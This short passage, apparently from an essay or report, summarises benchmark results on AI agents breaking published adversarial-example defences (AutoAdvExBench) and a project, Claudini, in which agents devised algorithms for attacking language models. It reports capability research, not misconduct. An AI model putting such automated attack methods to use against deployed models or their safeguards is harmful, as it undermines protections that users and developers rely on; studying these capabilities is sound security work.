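Results improved within months. In the July conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences. Several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Models have become far better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Agents have also begun to invent attack methods. In *Claudini*, their algorithms for attacking language models outperformed existing ones.
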